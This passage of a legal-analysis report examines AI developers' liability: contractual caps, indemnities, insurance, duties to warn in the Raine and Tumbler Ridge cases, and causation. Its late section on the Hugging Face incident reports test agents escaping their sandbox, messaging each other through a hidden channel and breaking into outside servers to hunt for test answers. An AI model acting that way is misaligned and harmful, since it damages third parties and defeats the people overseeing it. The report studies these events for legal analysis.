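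CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss Delta's lawsuit as an attempt to get around their contract and its damages cap, NBC Philadelphia reported. The contract, signed in June 2022, also excluded indirect and consequential damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe rejected Delta's argument that applying the economic loss rule would defeat the parties' intentions. She reasoned that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid the rule, as quoted in Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. But she let Delta pursue its claim of gross negligence. Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and CrowdStrike's president had publicly admitted that the company had done something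 "horribly wrong".

She also allowed the trespass claim and a narrower fraud claim over an alleged promise not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. Transportation Today's coverage emphasised the claims she had dismissed, while AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reported that most of the case could proceed.

The ruling sent the case into discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, without deciding whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent or how much it might owe. The Star reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted Delta would lose or Georgia law would limit damages to the "single-digit millions of dollars". That would be less than 2% of Delta's claimed loss, not far from the hospital's 1.25%. The US government separately investigated Delta over the disruption and closed the investigation in June 2026, according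 to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

Airline passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike and sued it in a federal court in Texas. The court dismissed their case in June 2025, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. It held that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even claims against a company that isn't an airline. The passengers appealed. The court's reasoning applies only to air travel, so it would not stop a hospital patient from suing a developer.

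CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued in Texas, alleging that the company had misled them about how well it tested its software. Such a suit compensates investors for a fall in the share price but does not compensate customers whose computers crashed.

Delta's case suggests that a customer with a very large loss may be able to get past a liability cap, at least at the first stage of a lawsuit, if the failure looks extreme. This is easier when the product itself caused the harm. Testing the update on one machine would have revealed the crash, but no single test would show that a monitor would miss a particular attack a year later. A hospital suing over a missed attack would therefore usually have a weaker gross negligence claim than Delta.

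### Voluntary promises to pay

Some security companies promise to pay when their products fail. In 2016 SentinelOne offered customers $1,000 for each computer hit by ransomware that its product did not stop, up to $1 million. CrowdStrike followed in 2018 with a warranty of up to $1 million for customers of its fully managed service. These warranties have conditions, and CrowdStrike's covers the cost of responding to a breach, such as investigators and legal advice, but not lost business. A $1 million payment would cover 2.5% of the hospital's loss, but the hospital would not have to prove carelessness, which could save it years of litigation.

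AI developers make more generous promises about copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify paying customers, which means they promise to cover intellectual property claims that others bring over the customer's use of a model. Neither company applies its liability cap to this promise. OpenAI withdraws its protection for the model's output if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. It also excludes beta products and trademark claims.

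Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets more detailed conditions for customers who configure the safety settings themselves. They must instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test their application for copied material, and keep a report that Microsoft can see if a claim arises. For most text applications, they must also leave on one filter that looks for protected text and another that blocks attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Customers normally get six months to meet a new requirement. The commitment excludes trademark claims and free services, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*.

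Developers are willing to accept large liabilities if the harm is well defined and they can check that the customer used their safeguards. Missed attacks are riskier for them because a single new method of intrusion could get past the same monitor at hundreds of hospitals in one week, whereas copyright claims tend to arrive one at a time. A narrower promise seems more realistic. A developer could agree to pay up to a fixed sum if its own model carried out the attack and the hospital had kept the monitor on the recommended settings. The developer has more influence over that risk than over attacks from outside.

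### Insurance

The hospital's own insurance may matter more than any claim against the developer. The analytics company Parametrix estimated in 2024 that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss.

Insurance does not guarantee quick payment. In July 2026, two years after the outage, United Airlines was still in court with one of its cyber insurers, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer argued that it owed nothing because others had already fully compensated the airline. In a separate dispute, a federal court in Texas ruled for Southwest Airlines against its insurer, Liberty. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court held that a policyholder can claim unpaid benefits as damages under state law, and potentially three times that amount.

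An insurer that takes over the hospital's claim against the developer, as insurers did against Trustwave, can't recover more than the hospital could have. If the contract caps the developer's liability at $500,000, most of the loss stays with the insurer, which eventually raises hospitals' premiums.

Insurers have also begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. For years Munich Re has insured companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a similar policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London.

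The exclusions could affect patients, because general liability insurance typically pays claims for bodily injury. If a patient sued a hospital whose policy contained such an exclusion, the insurer might argue that her injury arose from generative AI because criminals had used a model in the attack. The hospital would reply that the clause was meant for AI the hospital itself uses. The outcome would depend on the clause's exact wording, so a hospital should settle this point before buying the policy.

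### Whether hospitals should be free to accept a cap

The argument for enforcing caps is that someone has to pay for the risk. Suppose the hospital has a 1% chance each year of suffering a $40 million attack that the monitor misses. Promising to cover every such loss would cost the developer an average of $400,000 a year, leaving only $100,000 of the monitor fee to run the service. The hospital might sensibly prefer to buy a cheap monitor with a low cap and a separate insurance policy. Without a cap, a smaller security company might be unable to offer the monitor.

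A negligence rule would cost the developer much less. If it had been careless in a quarter of those cases, paying for that quarter in full would cost $100,000 a year. Some hospitals would pay $600,000 for a monitor on those terms. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms offer no such option, and switching between them would not help much because their caps are similar. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a rural hospital probably can't.

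Liability caps are easiest to defend when the developer discloses its test results and offers a higher cap at a stated price, because it knows far more than either hospital about how often the monitor misses attacks. The Biden administration's 2023 proposal might not have required either step, because it targeted full disclaimers by companies with market power. Caps also weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, which puts people who never agreed to them at greater risk.

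A liability cap in a hospital's contract with a developer doesn't bind a patient who sues the developer for an injury. Under the new EU directive, a contract cannot limit the compensation a manufacturer owes an injured person. But many patients will sue the hospital instead, because they know it and were in its care. If the hospital has to pay them, it can try to recover the money from the developer, but only up to the cap.

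Customers may even have to cover some of the developer's costs. Under its services agreement, OpenAI can require customers to cover third-party claims related to applications they build on its models, and the agreement's liability cap does not limit this obligation. If a hospital built a patient-record system on an OpenAI model and an injured patient sued OpenAI over it, the hospital might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower, covering claims about the customer's data and about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

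A hospital could reasonably accept a cap on what the developer pays for the hospital's lost revenue, but ask for no cap on compensation owed to injured patients. Developers already make a similar exception for copyright claims, so they would find it hard to argue that they can't make one for patients.

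## When the developer's system detects danger and no one acts

A developer that knew about a danger and did nothing is in a weaker legal position than one that never noticed it. The *Abacus* case suggests that knowledge can also turn a claim of ordinary carelessness into one of gross negligence. AI developers can collect much more evidence of what they knew than alarm companies, because their systems may score every message for signs of danger and store the results.

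### Missed dangers, unread alarms and decisions not to act

Suppose the criminals in the hospital case use the developer's model for two weeks to prepare their attack. The developer's system may not detect the danger. It may raise an alarm that nobody reads. Or an employee may read the alarm, decide it is probably nothing, and leave the account open.

A company can be negligent for missing a danger it should have known about, as well as for failing to act on one it knew about. But courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent, and that expected harm rises as the developer learns more about the danger. The table uses invented probabilities and the hospital's $40 million loss.

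| What the developer has | Chance that this account leads to the attack | Expected loss | Next precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1 in 10 million | $4 | An employee reads the messages, for $50 |
| An alarm that nobody has read | 1 in 10,000 | $4,000 | An employee reads the messages, for $50 |
| An employee's finding that the threat looks real | 1 in 20 | $2 million | Suspend the account and call the hospital, for $1,000 |

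Reading every customer's messages would cost far more than it saved. Once the system raises an alarm, a $50 review is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of preventing an attack. After an employee has found a real threat, the developer would struggle to justify skipping a call that costs $1,000.

Companies normally know things through their employees, so it is debatable whether a company "knows" about an alarm sitting unread on its server. For ordinary negligence, the hospital may not need to prove that the company knew, since it can argue that a reasonable company reads its own alarms. Actual knowledge matters more for gross negligence and punitive damages.

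A decision not to act isn't always the most blameworthy of the three. An employee who read the messages carefully, applied sensible criteria and reached the wrong conclusion may not have been negligent, whereas a company that generated thousands of alarms and hired nobody to read them would be harder to defend.

The design of a safety product also affects who is at fault. Anthropic's monitor alerts the customer's own staff, so if the hospital used it and ignored an alarm, the hospital would bear most of the blame. But with this design, Anthropic's employees learn less about attacks on its customers.

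### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age.

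The parents also say that the system rated the last photograph he uploaded as a 0% risk, Courthouse News reports. If so, it missed the danger in that photograph after detecting it in hundreds of messages. One high-scoring message could be a false alarm, but a count of them that rises for four months is much harder to dismiss. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*, Briefly's summary of the company's response.

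The number of flags doesn't show whether any employee saw them. If nobody did, the parents would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have had someone review them. Their case is about a decision not to act if an employee did see the flags. OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and described plans to connect people with licensed therapists through ChatGPT. Privacy may be a good reason not to call the police about a suicidal teenager, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI let the flagged conversations continue.

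In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam's death (Ostrovsky, 2025). The complaint alleges that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care. The amendment changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. The new charge concerns what managers knew about the risk to users in general, so the parents could try to prove it from internal documents even if no employee had ever read Adam's messages.

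OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a November 2025 filing, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Raine is now one of a group of coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese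 Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). That distinction matters for the strict liability claims but much less for negligence, which can apply to either.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had opened another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

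OpenAI had flagged the account after she repeatedly described gun violence, and employees debated calling the police before the company decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company had judged that the content did not meet its threshold for reporting, according to reddogsecurity's *Who Pays When It Breaks*. In the spring Sam Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

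If the Journal's report is right, this was a decision not to act, so the question of whether an unread score counts as knowledge does not arise. But banning an account for breaking the rules does not show that OpenAI expected its owner to commit murder eight months later. A court would need to see what the employees had read and what the reporting threshold was. It might find that the employees applied the threshold correctly but that OpenAI had set it too high.

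Because of the second account, the victims could also argue that OpenAI carelessly failed to keep out someone it had already banned. This claim does not depend on any duty to call the police. The criminals in the hospital case might likewise lose one account and return the next day with a new email address. Reasonable care probably requires some effort to recognise returning users, though it can't require that effort to always succeed.

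Victims, their families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. The victims and families accuse it of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. After plaintiffs announced 30 new suits in September, the province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). That month OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that British Columbia's courts were better placed to hear them, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

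A fuller version of OpenAI's argument for dismissal became public on December 7. The company says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also says her use fell by over 90% after she complained about the newer version and wrote that she would switch to another AI tool. The plaintiffs say updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get, which OpenAI disputes.

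These figures help OpenAI show that its safeguards often worked, but they also make it harder to argue that its systems missed the danger. The 100 referrals to help in Raine create the same problem. OpenAI can reply that people get refusals for many reasons, and that even many refusals do not reveal a plan to attack a school.

On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, for example of advice on weapons. The magazine Mother Jones had already reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on improving it. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI will have a harder time arguing that it was only a bystander.

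### The duty to warn

OpenAI's main argument on duty is that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. Campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but soon released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her two months later.

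The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the circumstances, they might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step. The duty arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient.

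Later law narrowed the *Tarasoff* duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one. He killed a child within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because there was no identifiable victim. A California statute now makes therapists liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Other states have different rules, and *Tarasoff* would not bind a Canadian court.

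*Thompson* is a serious obstacle for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs if California law applies, unless the logs show that Van Rootselaar had singled out the school or particular people. OpenAI makes a broader argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Van Rootselaar, whose account OpenAI had banned for describing violence.

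A case from April 2026 fits the conditions better. A woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger from him. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The potential victim was identifiable, and OpenAI could comply without reporting anyone to the police. But the judge issued only a temporary emergency order and did not rule that OpenAI owed her damages.

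*Tarasoff* supports the case brought by Adam Raine's parents less because it concerns danger to people other than the patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court held that *Tarasoff* did not require a psychiatrist to warn parents that their daughter might kill herself. The Raines therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's duties to its own user.

In the hospital case, the hospital would be an identifiable victim if the criminals named it in their messages. It would still have to persuade a court that the duty covers a ransomware threat, which can endanger patients but isn't physical violence in the usual sense.

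### A therapist or a telephone company

If an AI developer resembled a telephone company, it would have no duty to warn anyone, because telephone companies carry conversations without listening to them. The table compares both with a developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers.

| | Therapist | Telephone company | Chatbot developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes part in the conversation | Yes | No | Yes, through its model |
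| Looks for danger in what people say | Yes | No | Often, mostly with software |
| Has professional training in judging danger | Yes | No | Usually not, though it can hire people who do |
| Knows the person | Well | As a subscriber | Sometimes only as an email address |
| Can act without telling anyone else | Can change the treatment | Can cut off the line | Can refuse requests or close the account |

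The telephone comparison is the weaker one, because a developer's model writes half of the conversation and its software may already be searching the user's half. OpenAI tried to invoke the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed. Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT. Her ruling was about public access to documents and did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

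The comparison with a therapist also has limits. A therapist examines a few dozen patients and can ask them follow-up questions in person, whereas a developer has millions of users, most of whom have never asked to be assessed. A novelist's messages can also look like those of someone planning a murder. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to require pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man to refer him to a psychiatrist, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering counselling. A developer could make the same argument, but it sells a service and may have staff whose job is to look for danger.

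Lange argues that a company that controls monitoring and decides when to intervene owes its users care and good faith. The duty is more demanding for a product designed for companionship or sensitive advice than for a productivity tool. His argument concerns ethical duties to users, so it supports the Raines more than the families in Tumbler Ridge.

What the product tells users can matter too. According to reddogsecurity, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, allege that ChatGPT showed him a message about handing him over to a human when no handover took place. If that is true, they can make an argument under the undertaking rule without comparing OpenAI to a therapist.

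Neither comparison justifies a general duty to report dangerous users, but a narrower duty would be easier to defend. Once employees found a credible threat, the developer would have to take reasonable steps within its control, such as closing the account and trying to keep the user from returning. It would have to warn someone outside the company only if the threat was serious and it knew whom to warn.

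### The incentive not to look

A developer that reviews more alarms collects more evidence that victims can use against it. Online services faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court ruled in favour of CompuServe, which did not screen what its users posted. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because the company screened its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The law removed the legal disadvantage of screening, but it also protected companies that did not screen.

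Suppose each year ten of a developer's users prepare attacks that would each cause $5 million of damage. A review team costing $2 million a year would detect all ten. It would stop six, mishandle two through carelessness, and misjudge two despite taking reasonable care. The table shows the developer's annual costs under three liability rules.

| Rule | With a review team | Without one |
|---|---|---|
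| No liability | $2 million | $0 |
| Liability for every attack it detected and did not stop | $22 million | $0 |
| Liability for carelessness, including carelessly failing to look | $12 million | $40 million |

The team reduces the damage from $50 million to $20 million under all three rules. But making the developer liable only for detected attacks gives it less reason to hire the team than no liability would. If courts treat ignorance as carelessness, liability gives the developer more reason to hire the team than no liability would, because a careful developer would have stopped eight of the ten attacks and a developer without the team has to pay for all eight.

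Victims would have to prove what a review team would have found, which is difficult if the developer kept no records. Lawmakers could require developers to monitor for certain dangers and keep the results for a fixed period, or courts could presume that missing records would have supported the victims. A legal duty to monitor would be expensive for small developers, and companies could not monitor models that people run on their own computers.

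Another reply is to protect reports made in good faith. US law on child sexual abuse material requires online services to report cases they know about and shields them from most liability for doing so, but does not require them to look for cases. Many large services look anyway, so the incentive not to look is evidently weaker than the table suggests. Companies also care about their reputations and don't want criminals as customers. But software can match copies of a known image far more reliably than it can tell a threat from a fantasy.

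US rules stop a claimant from using later repairs to prove that a company was negligent. Courts would go too far if they excluded monitoring records in the same way, because those records may be the only evidence that a developer had detected a danger. A person injured by a broken stair, by contrast, can usually prove that it was broken without mentioning the repair.

If the hospital has paid for a monitor, a developer that stopped looking would break its contract. The incentive to stop looking therefore matters most for the built-in safeguards on the criminals' account, which no contract with the hospital covers.

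### Privacy and false reports

With more monitoring, more strangers may read private conversations. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about this and that outside companies had reviewed millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A developer could therefore be sued for monitoring too much or too little. People who expect to be reported to the police may also stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and some of them will not tell anyone else.

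False reports can do serious harm. Police sent to someone in a mental health crisis may make the situation more dangerous, and a wrongly reported teenager may have trouble clearing their name. If developers were liable only for threats they failed to report, they would report almost anything, leaving police less time for real threats. Legal protection for good-faith reports would make this worse unless it came with conditions. A reasonable condition would be that a trained person had read the conversation and recorded why it met a published standard.

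The developer also has options other than calling the police. If a teenager is suicidal, it could alert a parent, unless the conversation suggested that the parent was part of the problem. In the hospital case, it could warn the hospital's security staff that someone was preparing an attack without passing on the conversation or naming the account holder. If the warning was wrong, the staff would have wasted an evening checking their systems. A warning to a school is much harder to keep anonymous, because it is of little use unless it names the person to look out for.

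## Whose act caused the harm

Even if the hospital proves that the developer owed it a duty and broke it, the developer pays nothing unless its carelessness was both a factual and a legal cause of the loss. Carelessness is a factual cause if the loss would not have happened without it. It is also a legal cause if the loss is closely enough connected to it for the developer to have to pay, which depends mostly on what the developer could have foreseen.

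### Whether a working monitor would have stopped the attack

The usual test for factual causation compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. The hospital has to show a more than 50% chance that it would have avoided the loss in that case.

Suppose, as before, that a carelessly run monitor catches 40% of intrusions and a well-run one catches 70%, including all those the careless one catches. Out of 100 intrusions, the careless monitor misses 60, and a well-run monitor would have caught 30 of them. The chance that care would have made a difference is exactly 50%, so the hospital narrowly loses. If a well-run monitor catches 80% instead, it would have caught 40 of the 60, or 67%, and the hospital can recover its whole loss. A $40 million claim could therefore depend on a ten-point difference in a catch rate that nobody can measure precisely.

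An alarm also has to reach someone who acts on it in time. If the hospital's staff would have acted in time on only 70% of alarms, the 67% falls to 47% and the claim fails again. A monitor that blocks attacks by itself avoids this problem.

Averages matter less if the hospital kept a recording of its network traffic. An expert could run the recording through a properly configured copy of the monitor and see whether it raises an alarm. The developer could argue that the intruders would have found another way in, but a jury would probably give more weight to the test result.

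Some states relax the all-or-nothing rule in medical cases. They let a patient whose doctor carelessly reduced her chance of recovery claim part of her loss, even if she probably would not have recovered with proper care. Under that approach, the hospital could claim $20 million for a lost 50% chance. But courts have mostly limited this approach to medical malpractice, and the hospital would have trouble persuading one to extend it to software.

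### When a criminal makes the last choice

Older courts often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a man struck a match and ignited gasoline that had leaked into a street from a railroad tank car. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if he had been careless with the match, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

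Modern courts are more likely to ask whether the crime was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts takes this view. A monitor's purpose is to catch intruders, so its developer can hardly argue that an intrusion was unforeseeable. If the hospital can establish a duty, legal causation is probably one of the easier parts of its case after an outside attack. The developer would have a better argument about remote consequences. If the intruders used the hospital's computers to steal from a bank, for example, the bank's loss would have little to do with the monitor's purpose.

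Misuse of the developer's own model is harder to judge. California courts have faced a similar problem with stolen cars and treated it as a question of duty. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a car owner who left the key in the ignition was not liable for the thief's careless driving. But in *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), it upheld liability for leaving a two-ton truck overnight in a rough part of town with the key inside. Theft was more likely there, and an inexperienced driver could do more damage with a truck.

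Offering a general-purpose model to millions of customers is more like leaving the car. But if an employee finds that a customer is preparing to attack a hospital and the developer leaves the account open, that is more like leaving the truck.

The developer could still argue that the criminals would have switched to another model. This is plausible when freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. If it is probably true of this attack, factual causation fails. But the developer would be asking the court to assume that these criminals could have done the same damage with a weaker model. A court may also dislike the argument that someone else would have supplied the model.

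The hospital's case can be easier to prove when one developer sells both products. Suppose a careful review of the criminals' account would have had a 40% chance of stopping the attack, and a careful monitor a 50% chance. If two separate companies had been careless, the hospital might lose against both, because neither company's care would have had a better than even chance of stopping the attack. If one developer was careless in both jobs, the hospital can compare what happened with what would have happened had that developer done both properly. If the two chances are independent, the attack would still have succeeded only 30% of the time (60% of 50%), so the hospital would have had a 70% chance of avoiding the loss.

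This is a reason to treat a combined supplier differently even if nobody suspects its motives. But it applies only if the developer owed the hospital a duty in both jobs. The chances also may not be independent. If the account review and the monitor rely on the same model, they may miss the same attacks, and the combined figure could fall to 50%.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face arose from an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could break into software. No criminal directed it. The test, called ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that it had deliberately switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public services so it could measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet,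 but they found a way out.

Warning signs had appeared two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 12, during training, an agent (a copy of a model working through a task by itself) left a note for other agents in an internal service. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, but by July 8 agents were reaching the internet again.

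Three days later the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers to look for test answers. An internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this. The agents got into dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, but the intrusion did not improve their scores. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents had discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

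Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its AI-assisted monitoring. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had recorded more than 17,000 events and did not know which model was responsible. Its investigators used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the intrusion after commercial models refused to, and finished in hours instead of the usual days.

By either account of the attack, Hugging Face's monitoring detected it before OpenAI's did. OpenAI says its security system raised an alert on July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and that it connected the alert to the attack the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about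 the attack.

OpenAI's containment of its own test failed, not a safety product it had sold to Hugging Face, so a court ruling on the incident would not decide what a developer owes a hospital when a monitor misses an attack. Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI had undertaken to protect it, or that a better monitor would have caught the intruders. Factual causation is also simple, because the intrusion would not have happened without OpenAI's test. OpenAI could point out that its agents used passwords that users had left exposed and flaws in Hugging Face's software. But some of those flaws were previously unknown, so it would be hard to blame Hugging Face for not fixing them.

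### Foreseeing what a model will do

A claimant does not usually have to show that the defendant could have predicted the exact chain of events, only the general kind of harm. It would be enough that OpenAI could have predicted that a model trained to break into computers, running without its usual safeguards, might break into somebody else's, even if it could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

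OpenAI's best reply is that it had isolated the test environment and the models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. That might have been a good defence to a first escape in May, but it is much weaker for July, because by then an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood the significance of those earlier signs. But their colleagues' knowledge normally counts as OpenAI's own, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless.

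Future defendants will have more trouble calling such events unforeseeable. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot". In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat a model's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* expects the same change to affect companies that use AI agents as well as those that develop them. Almost any accident looks predictable once it has happened, so a fair court would look at what the developer knew before the harm, including the results of its own tests.

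### The lawsuits over the incident

On September 29, 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. California's anti-hacking law forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing someone else's computer to be accessed that way. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that about 1,200 agents used a hidden channel to communicate and about 700 took part in the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

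Knowledge is probably the hardest element to prove. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, and the late-May observations partly support it. But OpenAI could have known that agents had reached the internet without knowing that they were breaking into other companies' systems. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but this does not prove what any employee knew, particularly if nobody read it at the time.

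LASST does not own the computers that the agents broke into, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a private party challenge an unlawful business practice if it lost money or property because of it. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can sue on such grounds, which gives LASST's argument some support.

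Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST is seeking only a court order barring OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. OpenAI called the hack a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. Even a victory for LASST would not establish how much a developer owes the victim of such an attack.

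State officials began their inquiries earlier. The request from 15 state attorneys general to preserve documents was public by August 3 (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI later that month (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, and *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported his subpoena in early October.

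Bonta sued on November 16. His complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number would be stronger evidence if the state could show how many of the incidents came before July. The state wants civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

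The state also relies on public nuisance law, as the headline of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) indicates. This law covers conduct that endangers the public, and the state can use it to ask a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger without proving what any one victim lost. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its strengthened safeguards and published reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026).

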